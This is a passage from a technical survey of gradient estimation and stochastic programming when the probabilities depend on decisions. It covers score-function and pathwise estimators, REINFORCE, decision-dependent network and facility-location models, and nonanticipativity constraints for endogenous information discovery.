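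A queue needs more bookkeeping because one customer's delay can affect the next. Suppose the mean service time, x, is 2 minutes and three customers arrive at minutes 0, 2 and 6, with service times of 3, 1 and 2 minutes. The second customer waits a minute for the first to finish, and the third doesn't wait. Their times in the system are 3, 2 and 2 minutes. The program generates an exponential service time as −x ln u, where u is a uniform random number, so raising x by 1% lengthens every service by 1%. The first customer's time rises by 0.03 minutes. The second customer's rises by 0.04, because both the wait and the service are longer. The third customer's rises by only 0.02, because the server is still free when that customer arrives. The average increase is 0.03 minutes for an increase of 0.02 in x, which gives a derivative of 1.5.

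The score estimate from the same three customers is 0, because their service times average exactly 2 and the scores cancel. The score method gets its information from chance differences between outcomes and their means, so a short run may provide no information. The pathwise method measures the effect of x on every customer in the run.

### Choosing what counts as the random outcome

L'Ecuyer (1989), in *A Unified View of Infinitesimal Perturbation Analysis and Likelihood Ratios*, showed that both estimators come from the same formula and differ in what the modeller calls ω. If a simulation has cost h(x,ω) and ω has density p, the gradient of the expected cost is the mean of ∇ₓh + h ∇ₓlog p. When ω is the list of service times, h does not depend on x once ω is given, so only the score term, h ∇ₓlog p, remains. Taking ω to be the uniform random numbers used to generate those service times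 makes p independent of x and leaves only the pathwise term, ∇ₓh.

The modeller can also choose something in between, and sometimes has to. In one of L'Ecuyer's examples, a customer needs service of length kx with probability x, and no service otherwise. With k = 2, the mean service time is 2x² and its derivative is 4x.

If ω is a uniform number u, the service time is 2x when u is at most x, and 0 otherwise. Its derivative is 2 when the customer needs service and 0 otherwise, which averages to 2x. This is half the right answer, because the calculation omits the customers who start to need service when x rises. If ω is the service time, the score does not exist, because a service of length 2x is possible at x but impossible at any nearby setting. But if ω indicates only whether the customer needs service, both terms exist. The pathwise term contributes 2x from the longer services, and the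 score term contributes 2x from the larger share of customers who need service. L'Ecuyer tested this mixture on a queue of ten customers with 100,000 simulation runs. At x = 0.5, the estimate was 4.49 ± 0.05, and the exact derivative was 4.53.

A modeller can also move a decision from the cost into the distribution and then use the score. *Sensitivity Analysis of Discrete Event Systems by the 'Push Out' Method* (1990) introduced this technique, called *push-out*. *Push-in* does the reverse, and the modeller then differentiates the cost. Kleijnen and Rubinstein, who cite Rubinstein's 1992 work for both terms, point out that perturbation analysis corresponds to push-in.

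Suppose a contractor promises to finish within x weeks and pays a penalty of 1 if the project takes longer. The duration Y is exponential with a mean of one week, and the promise does not affect it. The expected penalty is e^(−x), with derivative −e^(−x). For any particular Y, the penalty is flat except for a jump at x = Y, so the pathwise derivative is 0 almost everywhere. Push-out, in the form that Fu gives for project networks, replaces Y by Y/x. The penalty now applies when Y/x exceeds the fixed threshold 1, and the density of Y/x depends on x. The score of this density is 1/x − Y/x, and its product with the penalty has expected value −e^(−x), the correct derivative. This reverses the dam example, because the modeller deliberately turns exogenous uncertainty into endogenous uncertainty to make the gradient easier to estimate.

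### Weak derivatives and a comparison

The mathematician Georg Pflug's method of *weak derivatives* avoids the score. Since total probability does not change, ∇ₓp has equal amounts of positive and negative mass. The modeller can therefore write it as c(p⁺ − p⁻), where p⁺ and p⁻ are ordinary densities and c is a number. The missing part of the gradient is then

c(E⁺[f(x,ω)] − E⁻[f(x,ω)]),

where E⁺ and E⁻ are averages under the two densities. The program simulates outcomes from each and takes the difference. In the version of the display example where interest is either 0 or 2, c is 1/8, and the two averages are simply the costs at 2 and at 0.

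Fu shows that this method works in some cases where the score does not exist. If ω is uniform between 0 and x, raising x makes new outcomes possible, and the log-density has no usable derivative at the edge. The weak derivative is 1/x times the difference between the cost at ω = x and the average cost. The drawback is the number of simulations, since the general method needs two extra runs per customer when a parameter affects every customer's service time. The modeller can often simplify the calculation.

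The table compares the variance of a single gradient estimate in the display example, at x = 2 and ε = 1/4. Every method gives the correct mean of 0. The weak-derivative version uses outcomes at equal distances above and below mean interest, with separate noise for the gradient of f.

| Method | Noise with standard deviation 1 | Noise with standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.06 | 7.26 |
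| Score, after subtracting the mean cost | 1.50 | 0.51 |
| Weak derivative | 1.07 | 0.08 |
| Pathwise | 1.00 | 0.01 |

With less noise, the plain score estimate gets worse, while the pathwise estimate becomes almost exact. When interest hardly varies at a given level of effort, the simulated outcomes give little evidence of how a shift in interest would change the cost. The score method compensates by multiplying small differences by large scores, but this also multiplies the cost that all outcomes share. Subtracting the mean cost removes that shared part.

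L'Ecuyer found large differences in precision between the methods on a more realistic problem, the expected lifetime of a machine that fails when too few of its components still work. For a machine that needs two of its eight components, the derivative of the expected lifetime with respect to the mean life of a component was 1.718. The interval was ±0.042 around the plain score estimate and ±0.004 around the pathwise estimate, so the score method would have needed roughly a hundred times as many runs to be as precise. L'Ecuyer concluded that perturbation analysis is typically the most efficient method when it applies.

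With a single parameter, finite differences can do nearly as well as the pathwise estimate if both simulations use the same random numbers. In the display example, the noise then affects both costs almost equally, and the difference quotient is exactly −z, the same as the pathwise estimate. Finite differences need a second run, which matters little for one parameter, but the number of runs grows with the number of parameters and becomes a serious drawback when there are hundreds.

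### When the estimates fail

The pathwise derivative can be wrong without any warning when the cost or the outcome jumps. Fu gives an example in which ω is uniform between 1 and 2 with probability x, and uniform between 0 and 1 otherwise. Its mean is x + 1/2, so the derivative of the mean is 1. Three ways of generating ω from uniform random numbers give the same distribution but different derivative estimates. The natural way uses one number to choose the interval and another to choose the point within it. For fixed random numbers, a small change in x almost never changes the outcome, so the estimate is 0. The second way uses a single number and makes ω vary continuously with x, and its estimates average 1. The third also uses a single number but leaves a jump, and its estimates average −1. A search that used the third would move in the wrong direction, and more simulation runs would not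 correct it.

Conditioning can often fix this by averaging over one random quantity with a formula instead of simulating it. For example, a project with two consecutive tasks either meets its deadline or misses it, so the simulated outcome jumps. But once the program has simulated the second task's duration, the probability that the first task will take longer than the remaining time is usually a smooth function of the first task's mean duration, which the program can differentiate.

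L'Ecuyer listed problems that neither method could handle in 1989, most of them involving thresholds. In one, a repair crew visits a machine whenever a component fails or reaches a certain age, replaces that component, and also replaces every other component above a second, lower age. A slight change to either age can alter the whole later sequence of replacements, so the cost jumps. If ω instead includes the replacement times, the score does not exist, because a sequence of times that is possible under one pair of ages is generally impossible under any other. Engineers had to use finite differences. By 2005 Fu had an estimator, based on conditioning, for a related problem in which a warehouse reorders when its stock falls below a threshold.

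The density route fails more visibly, through its variance. This limits one of its most attractive uses, which is to evaluate many decisions from a single run. If outcomes come from a simulation at x₀, then

F(x) = E[f(x,ω) p(x,ω)/p(x₀,ω)],

where the average is over outcomes at x₀ and the ratio corrects for how much more or less likely each would be at x. Kleijnen and Rubinstein simulated about 50,000 customers in a queue whose server was busy 80% of the time. From this one run they estimated the best service rate for ten different prices of speed. At a price for which the best rate was 2.00 customers per unit of time, they found 1.97. At another price, the best server would have been busy 88% of the time, more than in the simulation. The right answer there was 1.14, and they found 1.28, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.81. Glynn had warned in 1987 that the variance of the ratio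 generally grows exponentially with the length of the run whenever x differs from x₀.

Both methods also need a model of how x affects ω. The score requires the derivative of the log-density, while the pathwise derivative requires only the rate at which each outcome moves with x, which is ε in the display example. An engineer can get either from the simulation program. L'Ecuyer notes that the score method can even use observations of a real system if the system's distribution is known as a function of the decision. A shop manager with sales records has the observations but knows neither the density nor ε.

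### From queues to language models

There is one distribution that a decision-maker always knows, which is the distribution of its own random choices. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, used this to train neural networks whose units produce random outputs. A unit with weights w and input s produces output y with probability g(y|w,s). The environment then returns a reward r. Williams called the rule for changing the weights REINFORCE:

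Δw = α(r − b) ∇_w log g(y|w,s).

The last factor is the score, α is a step size, and b is a *baseline*, a number that must not depend on the current output. Williams proved that the average change is α times the gradient of the expected reward. For a unit that outputs y = 1 with probability q and y = 0 otherwise, where q is the logistic function of a weighted sum of its inputs, the score for each weight is (y − q) times the corresponding input. If the unit outputs 1 and the reward is above the baseline, a 1 becomes more likely the next time the same input appears. The theorem holds for any permitted baseline but does not identify the best one. Williams reported a general belief that a baseline estimated from past experience works better than a baseline of zero.

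The rule needs no model of the environment. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) places it in the same line of work as the papers by Glynn and by Reiman and Weiss, and uses a Markov decision process to explain why no model is needed. The probability of a sequence of states and actions is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the system's probabilities for each next state. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Given the actions, the system's terms do not contain the policy's parameters, so they vanish from the derivative and only the policy's terms remain.

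In the shop with busy and slow weeks, suppose the manager tosses a coin in each slow week and puts up a display with probability θ = 0.5. Looking only one week ahead, a display earns $700 on average after its cost, and no display earns $400. The derivative of expected profit with respect to θ is therefore $300. The score is 2 in weeks with a display and −2 in weeks without one. The average of profit times score is (2 × 700 − 2 × 400)/2 = $300, which the manager can compute from receipts without estimating how displays affect customers. Unlike Kumar and Becker's controller, which had to choose between models of the system, this one uses no models. But the estimate is noisy, and the manager must keep tossing the coin to obtain it.

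Over many weeks, the scores add up and the variance grows, as it does in a long queue. Baxter and Bartlett give less weight to older scores by multiplying each score by a factor β at every later step. This biases the gradient estimate, because actions can have effects long afterwards. They prove that the bias is small if 1/(1 − β) is large compared with the time it takes for the effect of the system's past states to fade, but bringing β closer to 1 increases the variance.

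Developers now train large language models with gradients of this kind. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it has just computed. Suppose it attempts a programming problem eight times and two of the programs pass all the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and the average reward, 0.25, as the baseline, the two successful answers get a weight of 0.75 and the other six get −0.25. The training program multiplies each weight by the derivative of the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens, and uses the results to adjust the model. The pathwise method does not work directly here, because tokens are discrete and the reward jumps between 0 and 1. The score method needs only the reward for each answer and the probabilities of its tokens, which the model computes exactly.

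Nobody has such a list of probabilities for a population that reacts to a decision. The shop manager can still use the score function by randomising the level of effort, because the manager then knows the distribution of effort. If effort varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the manager multiplies each resulting cost by the score of the effort, the variance of one estimate is about 500. It is 2.06 for an engineer who knows how interest depends on effort. The manager would need roughly 240 times as many observations for the same accuracy, which is why many methods for reacting populations try to estimate the reaction.

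## Stochastic programs with decision-dependent probabilities, 1988–2026

Building a factory or reinforcing a bridge is expensive, hard to reverse and often all-or-nothing, so planners usually want more than a direction for the next step, which is all a gradient search on a simulated queue has to find. Stochastic programming can give them a decision and a proof that no other is better, but the proof usually depends on convexity or linear formulas.

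Varaiya and Wets warned in 1988 that when the distribution depends on the decision, F may not be convex even when f is, and averaging the gradient of f no longer gives the gradient of F. Stochastic-gradient methods, which derive from the Robbins–Monro rule, therefore no longer find a solution, at least in the form stochastic programmers had used until then.

Varaiya and Wets advised researchers to look for special cases of this "richer, but ungainly" class of problems in which the classical methods still work, rather than for a general method. They pointed out that everything depends on how P_x varies with x.

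Their example was the translation ω = ζ − Hx. Once the decision has moved into the cost, F is convex whenever f is *jointly* convex in x and ω. The display cost x²/2 − xω is not jointly convex. It is 0 when effort and interest are both 0, and −2 when both are 2. When both are 1, it is −0.5, but a convex function could be at most −1 there, the average of the other two values. This is why the display problem could lose its convexity when ε was large.

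Dupačová describes a 1996 project-scheduling model by Plambeck and colleagues in which a manager can pay to shorten tasks. Setting task j's expected duration to x_j costs k_j/x_j, and the actual duration is uniformly distributed around x_j with a fixed spread. The project takes as long as its longest chain of consecutive tasks. This length is the maximum of several sums of task durations, so it is convex in all the durations jointly, and the cost k_j/x_j is also convex. The manager can therefore sample the random deviations from the expected durations many times, keep those samples fixed, and minimise the average cost over them, and any local minimum will be global.

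### Two bridges

When decisions are binary, P_x can take only a finite number of forms. Hellemo and colleagues describe a 2004 road network model of this kind by Viswanath, Peeta and Salman. Link e survives a disaster with probability p_e if the planner invests in it, and with a lower probability q_e otherwise. If x_e is 1 when the planner invests and 0 otherwise, the probability of survival is q_e + (p_e − q_e)x_e, which is linear in the decision. The 2010 highway study by Peeta and colleagues has the same structure.

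The difficulty lies in the joint distribution. Suppose a trip takes 10 minutes over bridge A, 20 minutes over bridge B, and 60 minutes by a detour if both bridges have failed. Each bridge fails with probability 0.1, or 0.02 after reinforcement. If failures are independent, the probability that both fail is

(0.1 − 0.08x_A)(0.1 − 0.08x_B),

and the expected trip time in minutes is

11.4 − 1.12x_A − 0.32x_B + 0.256x_A x_B.

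The last term multiplies two decisions. Reinforcing B saves 0.32 minutes if A is not reinforced, but only 0.064 minutes if it is, because drivers then rarely need B. A linear formula would give the same saving in both cases.

With two bridges, the planner can easily replace the product x_A x_B with a new variable w, requiring that w ≥ 0, w ≤ x_A, w ≤ x_B and w ≥ x_A + x_B − 1. When both decisions are 0 or 1, these constraints force w to equal the product. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial software solves many such programs well.

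A third bridge adds a product of three decisions, and every further link doubles the number of scenarios, so a network of 30 links has more than a billion. Hewitt and Pantuso (2025) report in *Production planning under demand and endogenous supply uncertainty* that Viswanath and colleagues used an approximate solution procedure.

### Customers who choose

Shabbir Ahmed's doctoral thesis of 2000 was, according to Hellemo and colleagues, the first attempt to model the relation between decisions and probabilities explicitly. Ahmed applied it to the design of networks, the selection of servers and the location of facilities. The probabilities come from Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. If option i has attractiveness a_i, and x_i is 1 when the planner offers it, a customer chooses it with probability

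a_i x_i / (a_0 + Σ_j a_j x_j),

where a_0 is the attractiveness of going elsewhere.

Suppose a retailer can open shop A, shop B or both. A has attractiveness 3, B has 2, and a competitor's shop has 3. A customer is worth $10 at A and $4 at B. If the retailer opens only A, half of all customers go there, and the average revenue per customer in the area is $5. If it opens both, A gets 37.5% of customers and B gets 25%, and the average falls to $4.75. Adding B therefore reduces revenue, even if B costs nothing to open, because half of B's customers would otherwise have gone to A, where each is worth $10. In a model with fixed demand at each site, the optimal choice would be to open both.

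The decisions now appear in both the numerator and the denominator of a fraction, so this is a *0–1 hyperbolic program*. One way to make it linear is to define t as 1 divided by the denominator. Each probability is then a_i times the product t x_i, and the constraint a_0 t + Σ_j a_j t x_j = 1 determines t. Since x_i is 0 or 1, linear constraints like those for the two bridges can replace each product. Ahmed reformulated the problem with binary variables and developed a specialised branch-and-bound algorithm.

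Luce's axiom makes the formula simple, but it can describe customers' choices poorly. In the example, B takes equal numbers of customers from A and from the competitor. If B were next door to A, it would probably take most of its customers from A, and opening it would be even worse.

### Scaling, mixing and reshaping

Hellemo and colleagues looked for ways to build a dependence on decisions into an ordinary program with recourse. In their models, a decision y changes the probability p_s of scenario s, and z_s is the corrective decision in that scenario. The objective is

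c_x x + c_y y + Σ_s p_s(y) q_s z_s,

where the c's and q_s are unit costs. Even if p_s is linear in y, the last term multiplies one decision by another.

They proposed three ways for y to act on the probabilities. The simplest is to *scale* the probabilities of a group of scenarios by y and let the others share the remainder in their original proportions. If the group has a total probability G to begin with, then

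p_s(y) = y p⁰_s inside the group, and p_s(y) = p⁰_s (1 − yG)/(1 − G) outside it.

For example, suppose low, medium and high demand each have probability 1/3. Setting y = 1/2 for high demand lowers its probability to 1/6 and raises the other two to 5/12.

Another possibility is to *mix* several distributions:

p_s(y) = Σ_i y_i p_{i,s}, with weights y_i that add up to one.

This suits a population made up of different groups whose sizes the planner can influence. Suppose high winter demand has probability 0.6 for homes with electric heating and 0.1 for other homes. If 40% of homes have electric heating, the mixture gives high demand a probability of 0.3. A subsidy that reduced their share to 20% would lower it to 0.2. (This treats the mixture as one random draw from the two groups, which is how Hellemo and colleagues interpret it.)

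The planner can also choose the *parameters* of a distribution directly. Hellemo and colleagues divided the range of outcomes into intervals, one per scenario, and used the Kumaraswamy distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has a simple formula. The probability of the interval from l to u is

(1 − l^a)^b − (1 − u^a)^b.

With a = b = 1, all outcomes are equally likely. Raising a to 2 reduces the probability of the lower half from 0.5 to 0.25. The normal distribution has no such formula, so modelling one with an adjustable mean required a close approximation with extra binary variables.

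Their test problem concerned an investor in power stations. In one instance, a campaign could raise mean demand by up to one standard deviation. The full campaign raised the best plan's expected profit from 0.009 to 0.134 in the model's units, and the plan used three of the ten available technologies instead of one. The data were synthetic, so the size of the gain means little, but an investor who took demand as given would have built too little capacity.

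### What a global solver could do

Hellemo and colleagues solved these models with BARON, a commercial program for non-convex problems. BARON replaces each product of variables with linear bounds to get a limit on how good any solution can be. For continuous variables, these bounds are loose. In the notation of the two-bridge example, if x_A and x_B are both 0.5, the bounds allow w to be anything from 0 to 0.5, although the product is 0.25. BARON therefore splits the range of a variable into parts, computes tighter bounds for each part, and discards any part that cannot contain the best solution.

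The table gives the time BARON needed to prove that it had found the optimum, with a limit of one hour.

| How y affects the probabilities | 10 scenarios | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 3 s | 9 s | 45 s |
| Scaling | over 1 h | 2 s | over 1 h | over 1 h | 67 s |
| Normal, adjustable mean | 4 s | over 1 h | over 1 h | 93 s | 429 s |
| Kumaraswamy | over 1 h | over 1 h | over 1 h | over 1 h | over 1 h |

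The form of the dependence mattered more than the number of scenarios. BARON solved all the mixing problems and none of the Kumaraswamy ones. In most of the unfinished runs it had found a good solution and almost proved it optimal, but in the largest Kumaraswamy problem its upper bound on profit was still nine times the profit of the best solution found.

BARON's speed also depended heavily on the order in which it split the variables. Once y is fixed, the scaling and mixing models become ordinary stochastic programs, so it helps to split the range of y first. With this rule, BARON was much faster than a decomposition method that Hellemo and colleagues had written for the purpose, but it was generally slower without the rule and with all the products multiplied out.

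Hellemo and colleagues knew of no earlier model in which probabilities depended continuously on decisions. Such models existed, though perhaps not among programs with recourse. Glynn's queues of 1987 had an adjustable service speed, and the project model of Plambeck and colleagues had adjustable mean durations. Simulation researchers had used continuous dependence for decades to find gradients, whereas Hellemo and colleagues wanted a proof of optimality.

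Abtahi and colleagues later found a continuous case with an explicit formula for the expected cost. In their model, research narrows the spread of a customer's normally distributed demand. If a facility's capacity for a customer equals mean demand, the expected shortage is about 0.4 times the standard deviation, or 8 units when the standard deviation is 20. Four times the research effort halves the shortage to 4 units, and nine times the effort reduces it to 2.7. The research has no value if no facility serves the customer, because all demand then goes unmet however precisely the planner can forecast it.

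The value of research therefore depends on which facilities are open. The expected cost is convex in the research effort when the locations are fixed. It is also convex in the locations when the effort is fixed and fractions of a facility are allowed, but it is not convex in both together. Abtahi and colleagues alternate between improving the locations and improving the effort. In their tests, this method found good plans much faster than a commercial solver, although it can stop at a plan that could be improved only by changing both at once.

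### Sorting the problems

Dupačová, whose survey dates from 2006, identified two favourable classes: problems in which decisions set the parameters of a known type of distribution, and problems in which they select from a finite list. With a finite list, the planner can in principle solve an ordinary stochastic program for each distribution d and keep the best result:

min over d of [ min over x in K(d) of E_{P_d} f(x,ω) ],

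where K(d) is the set of decisions compatible with d. Hellemo and colleagues added a third class, distortion, for the scaling and mixing models. They also placed all of these in a wider classification.

| Type | What decisions affect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probabilities | Reinforcing a bridge |
| 2 | What the planner learns, and when | Drilling a test well |
| 3 | Both | Drilling that reveals a reservoir's content and may damage it |
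| 4 (suggested) | The set of outcomes a robust plan must withstand | Robust versions of these problems |

Reviewers do not apply these labels consistently. Hellemo and colleagues knew of no published work on type 3 and placed a 1998 paper by Jonsbråten, Wets and Woodruff under type 2. But Pantuso and Hewitt describe the same paper as covering decisions that affect both the probabilities and the timing of observations. Jonsbråten, Wets and Woodruff also proposed a way to search a finite list without solving every program on it, by storing a bound for each distribution. The method is practical only when the list is short.

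### One cut for each distribution

A list with a distribution for every possible decision is often long. Hewitt and Pantuso explain that a factory's *yield*, the share of its output that is fit for sale, may depend on how much it produces. Workers improve with practice, which raises the yield, but machine wear and fatigue lower it. Suppose each of seven factories can run at one of five levels, and each combination of levels has its own distribution of yields. The list then contains 5⁷ = 78,125 distributions.

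Pantuso and Hewitt solve such problems by adapting the *L-shaped method*, which Van Slyke and Wets introduced in 1969 for fixed distributions. A master problem chooses x and contains a variable μ in place of the expected recourse cost. At first μ can be much too low, so the algorithm calculates the true expected recourse cost at the chosen x, adds a *cut* (a linear lower bound on μ that is exact at that x), and solves the master problem again. When the distribution is fixed, the expected recourse cost is convex, so the cut is never above it at any other x.

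When the distribution changes with x, a cut from one distribution can be too high for another and may exclude the best decision. Pantuso and Hewitt therefore divide the decisions into regions with one distribution each and restrict every cut to its own region:

μ ≥ (cut for region d) − U(1 − 1_d(x)).

Here 1_d(x) is 1 if x is in region d and 0 otherwise. U is large enough that the constraint has no effect when x is in any other region.

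They illustrate the method with a problem in which the total cost is x plus the larger of ω − x and x + 2. If x is between 0.5 and 3, ω is 4 with probability 0.7 and 12 with probability 0.3. If x is between 3.5 and 10, ω is 10 with probability 0.3 and 18 with probability 0.7.

| Step | x chosen | Total cost in the master problem | True expected cost | New cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.4 | μ ≥ 6.4 − x in the lower region |
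| 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 15.6 | μ ≥ 15.6 − x in the upper region |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 9.2 | μ ≥ 5 + 0.4x in the lower region |
| 4 | 1 | 6.4 | 6.4 | None: x = 1 is optimal |

The single cut in step 2 shows that no decision in the upper region can cost less than 15.6, so the algorithm never returns there. The first choice, x = 0.5, was as good as the last, and the other steps were needed only to prove that no decision was better.

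Pantuso and Hewitt compared the L-shaped method with the commercial solver CPLEX on 2,480 randomly generated production problems. CPLEX received each problem in full, with every distribution written out, and could use up to 32 processor threads, while the L-shaped method used one. The time limit was 30 minutes.

| Problem | Most distributions | Solved by L-shaped method | Average time | Solved by CPLEX | Average time |
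|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single market | 78,125 | 100% | 0.04 s | 91% | 12 s |
| Delivery to five places | 3,125 | 96% | 96 s | 32% | 463 s |
| Fixed batches, whole trucks | 3,125 | 100% | 356 s | 50% | 333 s |

Each average covers only the problems that method solved, so CPLEX's slightly lower time in the last row probably comes from the easier half of the set. The method's advantage in memory was just as large. It rarely needed more than a megabyte, while CPLEX ran out of memory on a third of the delivery problems.

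### How far the method reaches

Pantuso applied the same idea to choosing sites for facilities. The sites are grouped into geographical zones, and the distribution of demand depends on which zones have at least one open facility, so |Z| zones give 2^|Z| distributions. In one version, an open facility in a customer's nearest zone raises mean demand by 50%, one in the second nearest by 25%, and so on. In another, facilities in more distant zones reduce demand.

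The L-shaped method solved all 4,032 test problems, which had up to 25 sites, 100 customers and ten zones. With ten zones, and therefore 1,024 distributions, the average solution time ranged from three and a half to just over five minutes, depending on the pattern of demand. CPLEX found no feasible plan for any problem of that size.

In further tests with 20 sites, the method solved every problem with 15 zones, taking 71 minutes on average. With 17 zones, it came within 0.5% of a proven optimum in ten hours on 74 of 84 problems, and with 20 zones it did so on none. Problems with 2¹⁷ distributions took seven and a half hours on average, although Pantuso's abstract describes problems of up to that size as solved within minutes.

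The method uses little memory because it never writes out the whole problem at once. It slows down because it has to rule out almost every distribution individually, adding about one cut for each. Each additional zone doubles the number of distributions. Grouping sites into fewer zones keeps the problem manageable but makes the description of demand coarser.

Pantuso used a small case with eight sites and fifteen customers to test whether modelling the effect of location on demand is worth the extra effort. A plan that ignored the effect had an expected profit of 233,539. The plan that allowed for it opened one more facility and had an expected profit of 272,416, about 17% more. The gain fell to 6.6% when Pantuso halved the coefficients that link demand to location, and to 2.4% when they were a fifth of their original size. Pantuso had assumed these coefficients, and suggests estimating them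 from the results of earlier openings, models of customers' choices or expert judgement. A planner who expects the effect to be small might reasonably decide that a model with fixed probabilities is good enough.

*An SDDP Algorithm for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Arslan, Dowson and Morton, 2024) covers decisions over many periods. In its example, a seller of up to three products chooses in each period what to stock and which products to advertise, and advertising makes high demand more likely. The algorithm repeatedly simulates all the periods, then works backwards, adding cuts that estimate future costs. The cuts have to form a convex function, but the true future cost is the minimum of several convex functions, one per advertising plan, and is generally not convex. The algorithm is therefore not guaranteed to find the optimum, and the gap between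 the cost of its plan and its lower bound may never close.

During the simulations, Arslan and colleagues' algorithm gives every outcome the same probability. If it instead drew demand from the distribution its current plan produces, it would rarely sample outcomes that the plan makes unlikely, and its estimates of their costs would stay poor. Borkar and Varaiya's controllers have a similar problem.

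### Taking the decision out of the probabilities

*Solving Two-Stage Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty via Random Variable Transformation* extends the change of variables from the translation example to other distributions. The two-bridge example shows how this can remove the products. Each bridge is assigned a number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If u is below 0.02, the bridge fails even if the planner has reinforced it. If u is between 0.02 and 0.1, it fails unless the planner has reinforced it. If u is higher, it survives.

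In any one draw, whether a bridge fails is now a linear function of the decision to reinforce it. The planner can take 1,000 draws, give each a fixed probability of 1/1,000, and solve the recourse problem to find the shortest open route in each. The planner does not have to multiply probabilities, because each draw already contains a joint outcome for both bridges. The pathwise derivative would be useless here because a bridge either fails or survives, but solving a mixed-integer program does not require derivatives.

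Estimating an average trip time to similar precision takes no more draws for a network of 30 links than for one of two, provided that trip times vary by about the same amount. Sampling error is proportionally largest for rare events. Two unreinforced bridges both fail in about 10 of 1,000 draws, give or take 3, so the estimated probability of the 60-minute detour could easily be wrong by a third.

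For some classical distributions, the transformed problem is a mixed-integer linear program or a convex program, even when the original is neither. In tests on designing a network and protecting its facilities, solving the transformed problem worked better than solving the original, even when the original also had a mixed-integer linear form. With other distributions, the transformation may only move the difficulty elsewhere, as in the display example.

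## Decisions that determine what is learned and when, 1998–2017

A manufacturer often cannot tell what a product will cost to make until it has made some. Jonsbråten, Wets and Woodruff used this as their example in 1998. As Hellemo and colleagues describe it, making one product reveals that product's cost but not the costs of the others. The decision to produce affects when the manufacturer learns a cost, but not the probability that the cost is high or low.

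A factory needs 100 units of a part in each of two years. Design A costs $10 a unit. Design B is new and will cost either $8 or $13 a unit, with equal probability. B costs $10.50 on average, so a planner who replaces the uncertain cost with its mean will use A in both years and spend $2,000. Using B in the first year costs $1,050 on average, but in the second year the factory can keep B if it costs $8 (spending $800) or switch to A if it costs $13 (spending $1,000). The average total for the two years is then $1,950. Making only one unit of B in the first year, and the other 99 with A, lowers the average total to $1,900.50, because one unit is enough to reveal B's cost.

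Jonsbråten, Wets and Woodruff wrote the general problem as a joint choice of a decision and a distribution:

minimise ∫ f(x,ω) P(dω) over all pairs (P,x) in K,

where K is the set of permitted pairs. One way to fit the factory into this form is to let ω be what it has observed by the start of the second year. If it has made B, ω is $8 or $13 with equal probability. Otherwise ω is "no observation" with certainty. The distribution of ω depends on the decision, although the odds on B's cost do not.

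The problem is too general to solve in this form. It became manageable when both the distributions and the decisions controlling discovery were discrete. Once the planner has chosen which products to make in which year, the dates of all discoveries are fixed, and the remaining problem is an ordinary stochastic program. But ten new products allow 1,024 choices for the first year alone, so the number of programs quickly becomes large.

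### Constraints that switch on and off

A gas company learns the size and initial flow rate of an undersea gas field only by installing a well platform there. Goel and Grossmann modelled this problem in *A stochastic programming approach to planning of offshore gas field developments* (2004). A planner normally starts with a scenario tree, which branches wherever new information arrives. In this problem, the branches depend on investments the planner has not yet chosen, so the planner cannot draw the tree in advance.

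Goel and Grossmann instead gave each scenario its own copy of every decision and linked the copies with nonanticipativity constraints that apply only under certain conditions. If fields A and B can each be small (S) or large (L), there are four scenarios, SS, SL, LS and LL, with the size of A first. Li and Grossmann, in *A Review of Stochastic Programming Methods for Optimization of Process Systems*, distinguish *initial* constraints, which make the first decisions equal in all four scenarios, from *conditional* ones, which depend on which fields the company has drilled. If it drills only A in the first year, it learns A's size but not B's, so its next decisions must be the same in SS and SL, and the same in LS and LL. If it drills neither field, they must be the same in all four scenarios.

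For any two scenarios, let D be the set of fields whose sizes differ between them. Let b_{i,τ} be 1 if the company drills field i in year τ, and 0 otherwise. Let Z_t mean that the two scenarios are still indistinguishable after year t. Then

Z_t is true exactly when b_{i,τ} = 0 for every field i in D and every year τ ≤ t,

and the decisions must satisfy one of two alternatives:

either Z_t is true and the decisions for year t + 1 are equal in both scenarios, or Z_t is false.

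A mixed-integer solver needs this logic in the form of inequalities. If the scenarios differ only in field i, a variable z between 0 and 1 can represent Z_t, with

1 − Σ_{τ≤t} b_{i,τ} ≤ z ≤ 1 − b_{i,τ} for every τ ≤ t.

z must be 1 if the company has not drilled the field and 0 if it has. A further constraint can then limit the difference between the two scenarios' decisions to M(1 − z), where M is a large number, so the decisions must be the same when z is 1.

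### Which pairs need a constraint

Four scenarios form six pairs, but only four need conditional constraints. SS and LL differ in both fields, so they need no constraint of their own. Until the company drills either field, the constraints on SS–SL and SL–LL already make the decisions in SS and LL equal. Once it has drilled either one, it can tell SS from LL, and no constraint should apply. The same argument applies to SL and LS. Goel and Grossmann proved in general that only pairs differing in a single field need conditional constraints.

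Ten fields, each with two possible sizes, give 1,024 scenarios and 523,776 pairs of scenarios. Each scenario differs from ten others in exactly one field, so only 1,024 × 10/2 = 5,120 pairs matter, about a hundredth of the total.

This shortcut can fail if some combinations of sizes are missing. If geologists know that A and B are either both small or both large, only SS and LL remain. These differ in two fields, so the rule would impose no conditional constraint between them. After a first year without drilling, the company's plan could develop the fields only if they were large, even though the company had not learned their size. *A Graph Theoretic Approach to Non-Anticipativity Constraint Generation in Multistage Stochastic Programs* (Christian, Vinel and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds the smallest sufficient set of constraints for an incomplete list of scenarios. Lists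 are also incomplete when the planner works with a sample because the full list is too long.

### Putting a price on hindsight

Even 5,120 pairs, each with constraints for every year, make a very large program. Without the constraints it would split into 1,024 separate problems, one for each scenario, but the solution would assume that the company knew every field's size from the start. *Lagrangean relaxation* keeps the problems separate but penalises decisions that use this knowledge.

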